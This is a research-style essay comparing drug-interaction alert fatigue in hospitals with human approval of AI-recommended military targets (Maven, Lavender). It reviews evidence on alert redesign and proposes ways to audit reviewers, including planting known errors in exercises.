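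Officers have more to fear from refusing, because if they let a real threat pass, their own side may suffer deaths that everyone can trace to the decision. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The Navy reprimanded the captain for failing to defend the ship. The crew of the *Vincennes* surely knew about the *Stark* when they shot down Flight 655 fourteen months later. The Navy disciplined no one for shooting down the plane.

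Armies sometimes punish people for wrong strikes. The American military disciplined 16 people over the strike on the hospital in Kunduz, though it brought no criminal charges. But investigations can also end without finding fault. According to an account in Sahan Journal, the Pentagon's inquiry into the El Buur strike acknowledged the deaths of the woman and child but found that the people involved had followed standard procedures. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* argues that militaries often treat such failures as unavoidable accidents. An officer who reads that a wrong strike followed standard procedures has little reason to review the next target differently. Blame may also depend on where the strike happens. Manson writes that during Maven's early use in Somalia, "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" as in more prominent wars.

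Wrong strikes also harm the military. Officials from the Joint Staff and regional commands told the DoD Inspector General that misidentification wastes munitions, takes staff away from their work and can increase local resistance. This may be why so many commanders opposed the cuts to civilian-harm staff. But these problems often affect other people months later, while an officer who refuses a strike may face a disappointed commander the same day.

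Pressure for speed makes refusal harder still. According to Airwars, the head of the geospatial agency said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". That total includes targets the software dismisses, so some would never reach a human reviewer. If all 1,000 did, six people could give each one 20 seconds, but half an hour each would take 500 people. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that such tight timetables turn supervision into rubber-stamping. That is a reasonable prediction, but a commander could instead hire more reviewers or strike fewer targets.

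### Changing one condition at a time

Giving reviewers independent information has the best experimental support. When few alarms were true, Manzey and colleagues' students ignored most alarms if they had no access to the facts and checked nearly all of them if they did, although the two groups took part in separate experiments. Access mattered less when nearly all alarms were true, so giving officers a second source of intelligence might change little if they expect the machine to be right.

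In the image-search experiments that Caruso and colleagues reviewed, feedback made people more reluctant to report rare targets. If the same holds for prescriptions and target lists, even full and accurate feedback could reinforce doctors' habit of overriding warnings and officers' habit of approving targets, because doctors would mostly learn that their overrides were harmless and officers that their approvals were sound. Hospitals and armies may therefore need more than feedback to make reviewers more careful.

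Feedback about a specific error may work better. Doctors in Leuven readily corrected the anticoagulant mistakes that pharmacists pointed out, but that doesn't show they overrode fewer alerts afterwards.

In a laboratory experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that volunteers who expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation-bias errors than others did. It probably matters what people have to answer for. An officer whose commander counts approved targets is accountable for output, which could encourage approval, but the experiment didn't test that. Having to give an explanation may also be too weak a form of accountability to change much. Leuven required a typed reason and password, but doctors there still overrode most alerts. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many they would have overridden if they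 could have clicked straight through.

The evidence on how checking time affects review is mixed. In Manzey and colleagues' study, the number of other tasks the students had seemed to matter more than how long each check took. An officer's total workload may likewise matter more than the time needed to examine each target.

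## What has medicine learned from trying to repair its alerts?

Hospitals have found it fairly easy to reduce the number of drug warnings, but much harder to show that patients are safer as a result. O'Sullivan and colleagues found 18 studies of ways to reduce alert fatigue, but researchers seldom measure clinical outcomes. They more often judge a repair by how many alerts remain or by the share clinicians accept, which can rise even if no clinician changes their behavior.

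### Raising the threshold

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, stopped showing drug interaction alerts graded "intermediate" and kept those graded "severe". *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of medication orders that set off an alert of any kind fell from 25.6% to 16.0%.

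Several alerts could appear in one window with a single button to dismiss them all, so the researchers also looked at orders that set off only one alert. In this group, staff accepted 2.1% of interaction alerts before the change and 3.9% after it. But the number they accepted fell from 398 to 175, because the hospital showed 4,461 of these alerts instead of 19,217.

The acceptance rate could have risen without anyone paying more attention. Suppose staff had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones. Hiding the intermediate alerts would then have raised the overall rate from about 2.1% to 3.9%. The published figures don't separate the two grades before the change, so they can't rule this out.

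The alerts that the hospital didn't change are a better test of whether staff had become more attentive. The hospital had hoped that staff would take more notice of these once there were fewer interaction alerts. Staff accepted 7.7% of duplicate-drug warnings both before and after the change, and their acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. The comparison isn't perfect, because some of these warnings used to share a window with an intermediate interaction alert and so entered the single-alert group only after the change. Still, it gives no sign that removing thousands of alerts made staff more careful with the rest.

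The change may also have had a downside, because staff had been cancelling some orders in response to intermediate alerts, which no longer appeared. Nobody measured whether any of those cancellations had protected a patient, and the software couldn't show whether staff had reordered the drug afterwards. Knight and colleagues cite another study that tested a stricter threshold for alerts about drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm. Limiting the alerts to the drugs most clearly linked to the problem would have identified fewer than half of the patients at risk of a dangerous arrhythmia, and the remaining alerts would have been no more accurate.

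The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) nevertheless recommends limiting interaction alerts to severe risks. It also advises hospitals to track override rates and ask users for feedback. A hospital that followed this advice would probably lower its override rate whether or not its patients became safer.

Asking clinicians may not show which alerts to remove. In the Leuven survey by Van De Sijpe and colleagues, 36.4% of those who named a least useful alert chose the one about combining anticoagulants. But 31.2% of those who answered the question about the most useful alerts named the same one. Both views were reasonable, since nearly all of these alerts were false but the few true ones concerned a serious danger.

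### Removing only the false alarms

Leuven's hospital later repaired the rule behind many of those false alarms by replacing the fixed seven-day window with customized screening intervals for interactions that were especially common or clinically important. *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals* (2024) examined 100 randomly chosen days before and after the change. Alerts fell from 9.8 to 6.3 per hundred prescriptions, or about 201 fewer a day. These counts evidently include alerts less serious than the "very severe" ones in the earlier Leuven study.

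The new intervals did not reduce the share of real interactions that the software catches. The software in Leuven became better at distinguishing two drugs taken together from one drug replacing another, so the hospital could remove false alarms without losing true ones, whereas the hospital in Baltimore had hidden true warnings about lesser dangers along with the false ones. But the Leuven study measured the number of alerts, not whether doctors took the remaining ones more seriously or whether fewer patients came to harm.

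### Letting only the worst alerts interrupt

Many hospitals keep the lesser warnings but display them less forcefully. In Leuven, physicians and pharmacists regraded the more serious interactions in a commercial database into three tiers. Only the top tier requires the doctor to justify an override. Alerts in the middle tier interrupt but need no justification, and the rest appear in a ribbon on the screen without interrupting. Prescribers still overrode most alerts in the top tier, so ranking alone doesn't guarantee that doctors will heed the alerts an expert panel considers most serious.

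Ranking alerts may work better when combined with other changes. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* describes a hospital that adjusted its alerts' severity tiers, appearance, fit to the patient and screening intervals. Prescribers became about four times as likely to accept an alert (risk ratio 4.02, 95% confidence interval 3.17 to 5.10). Hiding ignored alerts can't explain this result, because the number of alerts also rose, from 1,087 in eight months to 2,630 in the next eight. But the hospital made these changes together and had no comparison group, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

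#### A trial in intensive care

The best test of showing only the most serious alerts comes from nine Dutch intensive care units. A national panel of intensive care physicians and hospital pharmacists decided which drug combinations were dangerous enough, or needed enough extra monitoring, to justify an alert in intensive care. Many interactions that matter on an ordinary ward matter less there, because staff watch patients continuously. The units switched to the tailored alerts at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare patients before and after the switch while accounting for other changes over time.

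According to Medical Xpress' *Study shows a computerized decision support system reduces high-risk drug combinations* (2024), patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations under the tailored system (confidence interval 5% to 18%), and staff monitored the remaining ones better. Patients also spent less time in intensive care. The trial included 9,887 patients.

The researchers counted the drugs that patients received, so merely hiding alerts that doctors ignored could not have produced the improvement. But only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so staff in the other four presumably saw more alerts than they were used to. The trial is therefore good evidence that a short, carefully chosen list of warnings works better than what these units had before, but weaker evidence that cutting alerts makes people attend to the rest.

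#### Warnings that don't interrupt

A warning can also change prescribing without stopping the doctor. Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar (2026), in *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention*, ran a randomized experiment with about 1,700 doctors who used HealthPlix, the largest electronic medical record system for doctors in India. One group saw major drug interactions highlighted as they wrote a prescription, and could act on the highlight or ignore it. Across 2.81 million prescriptions, these doctors prescribed 8.6% fewer major interactions than the group that saw no highlights.

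Part of the reduction came from doctors removing a drug after seeing the highlight, and the rest came from doctors writing safer prescriptions in the first place. The second effect appeared after a few days and grew, and it extended to combinations the software had not previously highlighted for that doctor. Desensitization would have produced the opposite pattern. The highlights did not reduce how many patients doctors saw or increase the time they spent on a prescription.

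The experiment tested highlights against no warning, so it can't show whether pop-ups would have worked better or worse. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* includes two before-and-after studies in which acceptance was higher for alerts that interrupted. Acceptance also doesn't measure learning, because a doctor who has learned to avoid a combination never triggers the alert again. A tool that teaches doctors to avoid the easy cases may even have a higher override rate later, since a larger share of the remaining alerts will concern combinations that doctors chose deliberately.

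### Blocking the order

Some hospitals have instead made certain alerts very hard to override. The warfarin trial that ended early tested one such alert, a "nearly hard stop", in 2006. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania applied it to orders that combined warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a pair that can cause serious bleeding. The software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either this alert or the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened.

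Strom told Penn Medicine that the pair was one of the "very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". The university's ethics board at first rejected the study because it thought the hard stop would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. After about six months, the board stopped the trial because the hard stop had delayed the antibiotic for two patients and warfarin for two others. None of the four came to harm.

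The hard stop succeeded by the trial's main measure. Clinicians gave the desired response to 57.2% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of 148 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have given it about 26 times instead of 111, so the hard stop produced roughly 85 additional desired responses, or about 21 for each delayed treatment. That could justify the delays if these responses prevented several hemorrhages, but not if most of the patients would have been fine on both drugs. The trial's measure can't distinguish these cases, because it counted a response as desired whenever the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, even if the patient urgently needed it.

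The control group's 13.5% may also understate the pharmacists' effect, since a change that followed a phone call half an hour later would not have counted. The two hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the clinician. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, such as to treat HIV.

### Using facts about the patient

A warning based only on two drug names appears whether the patient's heart rhythm is normal or already disturbed. In Leuven, 31.8% of the very severe alerts concerned pairs of drugs that can both lengthen the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical cycle taken from an electrocardiogram. A long interval can lead to a dangerous arrhythmia. Prescribers overrode 83.6% of these alerts, often explaining that the patient's interval was normal or that they were monitoring it. If the software had used the same electrocardiogram data,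 it could have withheld many of these alerts.

But a filter of this kind needs a recent test result. Pharmacists in Leuven reviewed 3,959 overrides of these alerts and wrote to the doctor about 146 of them, either because the interval was too long or because nobody had recorded it while the patient was taking both drugs. If the software treated a missing result as normal, it would hide the alerts for the second group, whose doctors may most need a reminder.

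*Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review, lists laboratory values as one of only two factors that raised acceptance of alerts in some studies and lowered it in others. In one randomized trial it describes, clinicians accepted drug-interaction alerts less often when the alerts displayed potassium levels associated with hyperkalemia (too much potassium in the blood). But the trial counted an alert as accepted only if the clinician changed the order, and clinicians who could see the potassium level may have decided to keep monitoring it instead.

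Studies of prescribing are more encouraging. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that alerts based on both a drug and a laboratory result improved prescribing in nine of 11 studies, a much better record than interaction alerts had.

### Putting a pharmacist in between

Pharmacists can supply context that the software lacks, and some hospitals have them screen alerts before a doctor sees them. *Development and assessment of PharmaCheck* describes one such system, which a hospital's internal medicine department tried for seven months in 2020. Twice every working day, the software searched for patients in any of 20 high-risk situations. A pharmacist assessed each alert using a standard decision chart and contacted the doctor only if the alert seemed to matter.

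This screening greatly reduces the number of false alarms that reach doctors. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* cites a study of PharmaCheck in which screening raised the share of alerts that were correct from 20.1% to 71%. The person doing the screening still has to read the false alarms, but has set aside time for the task and doesn't have a patient waiting. The designers of the hybrid system relied on this when they let their software flag many cases. Between 19% and 32% of the cases they tested set off an alert, and only 14% to 57% of the alerts were correct. Those rates would be hard to justify if the software interrupted doctors directly.

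Pharmacists in Leuven step in after a doctor has overridden an alert. Over two years, doctors accepted about 359 of the pharmacists' 453 recommendations, a fair number for a small service that also had other prescriptions to check.

Some kinds of alerts led to recommendations more often than others when pharmacists reviewed them. Alerts about anticoagulants made up 57% of the reviews but only 19% of the recommendations. For certain combinations of a statin and an antibiotic, pharmacists made a recommendation in 12.6% of reviews. If the customized intervals now remove most of the false anticoagulant alerts, the pharmacists should have more time for overrides like the statin-antibiotic ones.

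A second review catches mistakes the first missed, but it takes time. Leuven's service did not run on Sundays, and PharmaCheck's ran only on working days, so a patient could take several doses of a dangerous combination before anyone noticed. The Leuven study also had no comparison group, and the doctors might have corrected some of the 359 orders themselves a day later without the service.

### Filters that learn from past responses

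Machine learning offers a cheaper way to screen alerts. A typical filter learns from records of past alerts, including which ones clinicians overrode, and hides new alerts that resemble the overridden ones. AHRQ PSNet's *The potential for leveraging machine learning to filter medication alerts* summarizes a study in which such techniques could have cut alerts at one academic medical center by 54%.

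This method's weakness is that it treats clinicians' past behavior as the right answer. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that filters trained on user responses may perpetuate poor decisions. For example, a filter trained on doctors' responses to Leuven's anticoagulant alerts would learn that doctors override nearly all of them. It might then hide every alert, which would repeat the doctors' mistakes in the 88 cases in which the patient really was taking both drugs.

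A model can also suggest changes to alert rules for people to approve. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center built one that bases its suggestions on how staff respond to alerts. According to VUMC News' *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024), some suggestions matched changes that clinicians had already made by hand. The model also identified alerts that people dismissed because of problems elsewhere, such as in staffing or training, that a filter would have hidden. As of February 2024, a study of the effects on patient care was only under consideration.

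#### Fewer alerts at Sheba

Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses a machine-learning system called MedAware. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a collection of case studies, reports that MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based software, and that its alerts were five times as clinically relevant and caused more than eight times as many changes to prescriptions.

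The last figure almost certainly means eight times as many changes *per alert*. Suppose the old software gave 1,000 alerts and doctors changed 50 orders. MedAware would give about ten alerts, too few to produce 400 changes. At eight times the old rate per alert, doctors would change about four orders instead of 50. This could still be an improvement if most of the old changes were pointless, but the published ratios don't show whether they were.

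MedAware adds warnings as well as filtering them. At two academic medical centers in Boston, the existing software would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts. Reviewers who checked a sample of MedAware's alerts against patients' charts judged 79.7% clinically valid. So a hospital that replaced its old software would lose some useful warnings and gain others, and it couldn't detect either change by counting alerts.

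#### Language models

Software based on large language models can read the free-text notes that older systems ignore. HELIOT, a prototype for allergy and drug-reaction warnings, combines written descriptions of past reactions with information about drugs the patient has since tolerated. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* reports that, on synthetic patients, HELIOT was more accurate than conventional alerts and missed fewer real problems. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, found that pharmacists assisted by a language model were more accurate at identifying errors that could do serious harm. This finding supports giving pharmacists better tools, but the study didn't test whether a model can safely decide which alerts to hide.

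Hospitals have begun running randomized tests, but not yet on the hardest problem, which is choosing which drug warnings to hide. *SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized pilot of a machine-learning alert that discourages unnecessary repeat laboratory tests. A mistake by that software might cause a patient to miss a useful blood test, whereas a drug filter that hides the wrong warning could contribute to a hemorrhage.

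A scoping review by Graafsma and colleagues found ten studies of AI methods for improving hospital medication alerts. Hospitals had put the resulting alerts into use in only two of them. AHRQ PSNet notes that none of the studies reported testing its model on data from outside the institution that built it. A model trained in one hospital might hide important alerts in another where doctors prescribe differently.

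The headline results for these filters also leave out how many important alerts they suppress. To find that number, experts would have to grade a sample of the hidden alerts without knowing what the doctors had done. Among the attempts to reduce false alarms, Leuven's customized intervals, which didn't use machine learning, come closest to this standard because the researchers checked sensitivity as well as the number of alerts.

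### Clicks, prescriptions and injuries

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with acceptance rates by checking whether the cause of an alert later disappears. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* did this for 1,670 hospital cases. The cause disappeared during the patient's stay for 80.9% of interaction alerts, and the typical interaction alert lasted two days. This method can detect changes that a log of clicks would miss, such as when a doctor dismisses an alert in the morning and changes the drug after a ward round. But it can also overstate the effect of alerts, because a drug combination may end when a course of antibiotics finishes, even if nobody read the alert.

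The seven studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* that found some benefit to patients tested quite different alerts.

| Benefit to patients | What the alerts checked | Randomized? |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter stay in intensive care | Drug interactions | Yes |
| Lower risk of injury | The patient's condition, and preferred drugs | Yes |
| Fewer serious or life-threatening drug reactions | Laboratory results, interactions and allergies | No |
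| Shorter hospital stay | Doses | No |
| Fewer falls | Laboratory results, doses and preferred drugs | No |
| Less kidney impairment | Laboratory results | No |
| Less lengthening of the QT interval | The patient's condition | No |

Five of the seven used a laboratory result or the patient's condition, which supports making alerts more specific to the patient. Only the Dutch trial was confined to drug interactions, and experts had already narrowed its list to those that mattered in intensive care. Its shorter stays are an indirect sign of less harm, but better evidence than an acceptance rate. Baysari and colleagues, whose Australian study found no benefit from ordinary interaction alerts, also recommend a narrow range of warnings focused on harm to patients.

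The other repairs have weaker support. In Baltimore, the higher threshold reduced the number of alerts but was not shown to make anyone more attentive. The Leuven intervals removed false alarms but had no known effect on patients. The Pennsylvania hard stop changed far more orders than ordinary practice did, but its only documented effect on patients was delayed treatment for four of them. Pharmacists in Leuven corrected real mistakes, though nobody counted the injuries this prevented. For machine-learning filters, the published results mostly concern the alerts themselves.

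Shao and colleagues estimate that the highlights in India could save about 134 lives and $4.8 million in hospital costs a year. They calculated these figures from the fall in dangerous combinations, not from observed deaths or admissions. They found no difference between the two groups in how often patients came back to the clinic. They take this as evidence that the highlights did not harm the quality of care, but it is not direct evidence that patients were better off.

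## How should human review of targets be designed and measured?

Outsiders can't tell from a rejection rate alone whether an army's officers review machine-recommended targets well. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and two officers each reject ten, or 1%. The first rejects only wrong targets, while the second rejects ten at random and catches about one error. Both officers approve at least 90 wrong targets.

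A higher rejection rate doesn't prove good review either. If an officer rejected 100 targets at random, the rejection rate would match the machine's error rate, but the officer would approve about as many wrong targets as the careful officer who rejected only ten.

| What the officer does | Rejection rate | Wrong targets rejected (of 100) | Correct targets refused (of 900) | Wrong targets approved |
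|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 10, all wrong | 1% | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Rejects 10 at random | 1% | about 1 | about 9 | about 99 |
| Rejects 100 at random | 10% | about 10 | about 90 | about 90 |
| Rejects 100, all wrong | 10% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct ones the reviewer refuses, then:

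rejection rate = e × c + (1 − e) × w

The rejection rate alone can't show whether review is good, because it depends on how often the machine is wrong, how often reviewers reject its wrong targets, and how often they reject its correct ones. Knowing the machine's error rate helps a little, because if reviewers reject fewer targets than the machine gets wrong, some errors must have got through. But even if they reject as many as the machine gets wrong, they may be rejecting correct targets and approving wrong ones.

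### Errors caught and correct targets refused

An evaluator needs to measure both c and w, because an officer who rejects every target catches every error but also blocks every correct target. If c and w are equal, the officer can't tell wrong targets from correct ones.

Counting both the errors officers catch and the correct targets they refuse doesn't always show who is better. Suppose one officer catches 80 of the 100 errors and refuses 90 correct targets, while another catches 60 and refuses 18. The first prevents 20 more wrong strikes but refuses 72 more correct targets, so is better only if a wrong strike is more than 3.6 times as bad as a refused correct target. Commanders should set that ratio before they see anyone's scores, or they may choose one that favors the unit they already like.

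An army could collect the data by adapting the West Point experiment, in which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin sorted cadets' responses into correct use, correct rejection, automation bias and algorithm aversion. But it should count an error as missed whenever the final answer is wrong, even if the officer would have made the same mistake alone, because the person in the building dies either way. The officer's answer before seeing the machine's still helps to find the cause. An officer who switches from right to wrong has followed the machine, while one who was wrong from the start may need better intelligence or more practice.

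### Auditing real decisions

In live operations, nobody knows which recommendations are wrong. Independent experts could find out by reviewing a sample of past decisions, much as hospitals have graded overrides of drug warnings. They would have to check approvals as well as rejections, because every wrong recommendation that reviewers missed is among the approvals.

A simple random sample of 100 decisions by the officer who rejected ten targets would contain about one rejection, so auditors should sample rejections and approvals separately. If they checked all ten rejections and 200 of the 990 approvals, they would expect to find about 18 wrong approvals, which implies about 89 in total. They would then estimate that the officer caught ten of 99 errors, or 10%. This estimate would be rough. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 16%.

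Auditors need a record of what the officer saw, opened and decided. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) recommends that units routinely record how they use decision-support software and how well it works, and share performance figures with people trained to evaluate AI.

Medicine's experience suggests that grading decisions will be harder than calculating the results. Two teams of experts in Boston reached very different verdicts on similar overrides. Military auditors would need written criteria before they began, and they should grade separately whether the target was wrong and whether the officer could have discovered this in time. In Minab, an officer who saw only the outdated database entry might have acted reasonably, even though the building was a school. If auditors graded only the officer's conduct, they would pass that decision and leave the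 database uncorrected.

### Inserting known errors

Audits depend on someone establishing afterwards whether the recommendations were right. Testers can avoid this by planting recommendations they know are wrong. Airports test their screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Armies would be wiser to run such tests in exercises than during a war, when an officer could approve a planted error and set off a real strike if the software failed to withdraw it.

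A unit that catches all 60 planted errors in an exercise could still be missing about one error in 20. If its true miss rate is m, its chance of catching all 60 is (1 − m)^60. That chance is 5% when m is 4.9%, so 4.9% is the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence. If 3,700 of the names on Lavender's list were wrong, a unit with a perfect score in the exercise could still approve about 180 of them.

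A single miss in 60 would raise the upper limit from 4.9% to about 7.7%. To bring the limit down to 1%, the unit would have to catch 299 planted errors without missing any.

These limits apply to the unit as a whole. If 20 officers each see three of the 60 errors and catch them all, any one of them could still have a miss rate as high as 63%. The limits also widen when the errors are divided by kind. An exercise might include 15 mislabeled vehicles, 15 outdated records, 15 trucks that are real but carry farm workers, and 15 military sites that now have civilians living beside them. A unit that catches all 15 errors of one kind could still have a miss rate as high as about 18% for that kind. It could therefore have an excellent overall score even if its officers were poor at spotting outdated records, the kind of error that apparently led to the strike in Minab.

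Planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones. People searching images in laboratories miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, so an exercise in which half the recommendations are wrong would make officers look more alert than they are. But the rarer the errors, the longer the exercise must be. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, an exercise with 60 errors needs 600 recommendations, which at half an hour each would take 300 hours of officers' time. If 1% are wrong, it needs 6,000 recommendations and 3,000 hours. At 20 seconds each, the larger exercise would take only about 33 hours, but it would then measure how well officers catch errors in 20 seconds, not in half an hour.

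Even a realistic exercise lacks the fear and fatigue of combat, and officers who know it is an exercise may look for planted errors. The share of errors they catch is therefore probably an upper limit on what they would catch in war.

### What could carry over from medicine

Several changes that helped hospitals have plausible military versions. The evidence for them comes from clinics and laboratories, so an army should test them with planted errors before relying on them.

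#### Few warnings, each about one target

A warning would be more useful than the general database alerts reported before the Minab strike if it appeared when an officer was about to approve a particular building and gave a reason to stop. The reason might be that the building's entry dates from 2013 and a later image shows a new fence and a separate entrance. Hospitals have had their best results with short lists of warnings that experts chose for the setting, as in the Dutch intensive care units.

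Armies could also borrow Leuven's approach of giving each rule its own time limit. A ten-year-old record probably still identifies a bridge correctly but may be wrong about a barracks. Software that warned about every record older than a year would produce many false alarms.

For a few warnings, an army might go further and block approval until someone resolves the discrepancy. In Pennsylvania, a block of this kind delayed treatment for four patients. Delay usually matters less when the target is a building, which will still be there tomorrow.

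#### More time for riskier targets

Suppose a cell has 100 hours of officers' time to review 1,000 targets, or six minutes each if shared equally. It could instead give 45 minutes to each of the 100 riskiest targets and 100 seconds to each of the others. Risky targets might include buildings in towns, sites with old records and anything the software identified with low confidence.

Moving review time to the riskiest targets helps only if the cell can predict where the errors are. It is probably worthwhile if the riskiest tenth of the list contains half of the errors, but if that tenth contains only a tenth of them, the other targets lose review time for no gain. Auditors would therefore need to check some of the supposedly safe targets too. Probasco and colleagues also want commanders to consider risk when deciding whether a unit may use the software at all, by setting criteria for its use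 and withdrawing it if conditions change. They compare this to the way armies already tighten or loosen permission to use particular weapons.

#### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An analyst could label a vehicle in a video before Maven's yellow box appears. This is harder with a list like Lavender's, because officers know the software recommended every name on it. The army would have to mix in files that the software had not recommended and ask officers to judge each file without knowing whether it came from the list. That would take more time but produce the data needed to measure review.

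Having officers record a judgment before they see the software's output would probably help only modestly, since answering first made little difference to how often the veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI. It may be more useful to collect these blind judgments for a sample of targets, to check both the officers and the software, than to require them for every target.

#### A second reviewer with separate information

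Pharmacists catch some of doctors' mistakes partly because they review the case separately. Suppose two officers review targets and each catches half of the errors. If their mistakes are independent, the second catches half of what the first missed, and together they catch 75%. If both rely on the same outdated entry, they may miss the same errors and still catch only 50% together. Approval by a third or fourth officer using the same screen would add little protection.

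A second officer who reviews a target needs another source, such as recent images, a local map or an analyst who knows the town, and the authority to hold the strike. This second review has to come before anyone releases the weapon.

### Training, supervising the system, or redesigning the job

Critics of rapid approval as a safeguard disagree about what should replace it. Witnesses told Congress at a September 2026 hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI reduces the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Patricia Brennan, the Air Force officer who wrote The Washington Institute's analysis of the Iran war, concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations.

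Better training is the most obvious way to teach them, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suspect it helped the West Point cadets. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards that require users to understand what a system can and can't do. Probasco and colleagues propose a more detailed program in which operators of targeting software would study it, practice with it and pass an exam suited to their role before their commander qualified them. The whole unit would also have to be certified, frequently or even continuously, because the conditions in which it uses the software keep changing. An AI safety officer would advise operators and document mistakes.

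Tesla's driver-assistance software is an example of what can happen without such standards. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles after regulators found that drivers were misusing the software. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the company responded with a software update that added more prominent alerts and a written summary drivers could skip, but did not include training or certification. Regulators opened another investigation four months later.

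But training can't make up for a bad design. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, were professionals. After ice made the plane's speed readings inconsistent and the autopilot shut off, they stalled the aircraft, and the cockpit presented so many alerts at once that it was extremely hard to work out what was happening. The physicians in Pakistan also followed planted errors despite twenty hours of AI training. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research finding that the most effective designs prompted people to check the machine's output independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. If that is right, an army might gain more from putting a second source on the officer's screen than from another week of training.

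#### Supervising performance instead of single decisions

In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues that last-minute human overrides are the least reliable way to correct a targeting system. He imagines soldiers who have heard that a white van poses a threat and then see a white van. Any cues that could help them, such as the van's route or behavior, could in principle go into a model. He sees no reason to prefer a tired soldier's intuition to that model.

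Santoro would have commanders and designers decide in advance how to balance missed threats against civilian harm. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as strange outputs or engagements that drifted from the expected pattern. The people who designed, bought and deployed the system would also be responsible, with different consequences for honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, as military law already provides for soldiers.

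He is right that no reviewer can escape the trade-off between the two kinds of error, and that officers shouldn't each invent their own balance under fire. But his argument against overrides applies to an operator who has no more information than the system. An officer who can look up a building and find it listed as a school has more information, and can catch an error that adjusting the threshold would not fix. A person who finds a case strange can also ask for another look, which is often possible when the target is a building.

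Watching for drift would also miss some of the worst problems. A system that has been wrong about 10% of names since its first day isn't drifting, and one school mistakenly included among 1,000 targets wouldn't noticeably change the overall pattern. To notice that a system is killing the wrong people, supervisors need reliable information about who died, which the American campaign in Somalia suggests they may not get. Supervising the system is therefore useful alongside checking individual targets, but it is a weak replacement when there is time to check them.

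#### Approval as a design failure

Mikey Dickerson, who founded the U.S. Digital Service, argued in Military Times in March 2026 that a person whose only function is to approve a machine's actions is "a design failure". He argues that nobody can concentrate on a job that consists mostly of doing nothing, and that people who do such a job gradually lose the skill to supervise the machine. He thinks the illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight because it creates confidence without control.

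His main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982 whose operators had to confirm its actions. It often stopped with a poorly explained error message, and operators pressed "P" to proceed, some of them dozens or hundreds of times a day. When real malfunctions occurred, they pressed the key as usual. One operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses. Six patients received overdoses, and three of them died.

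The Therac-25 case is closer to drug alerts than to target lists. Its operators learned to dismiss warnings because most of them meant nothing, whereas Lavender's reviewers reportedly approved names from a list they believed was mostly right. The Therac-25 case still shows that frequent confirmation can become automatic, even when the operator is next to the patient's treatment room and has no wish to hurt anyone.

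Dickerson argues from engineering history, not from measurements of military review, and his article doesn't describe a better job for the human. One answer would be to require more than a click from the officer, such as a list of who uses the building and the source for that claim. An officer could still do this carelessly, as some hospital staff do when they give a reason for overriding a drug warning. Planting errors would show whether the extra work made officers more likely to refuse.

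### What current rules ask for

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Interfaces must make clear what the person has to do and what the system will do, give feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The Pentagon's director of testing sets standards for collecting data once a weapon is in use.

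Several of these provisions could support the measurements described above, but they don't set a share of errors that human reviewers must catch. The central phrase also has no agreed definition. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. That is a fair point about combat, but it gives an inspector no standard to check against.

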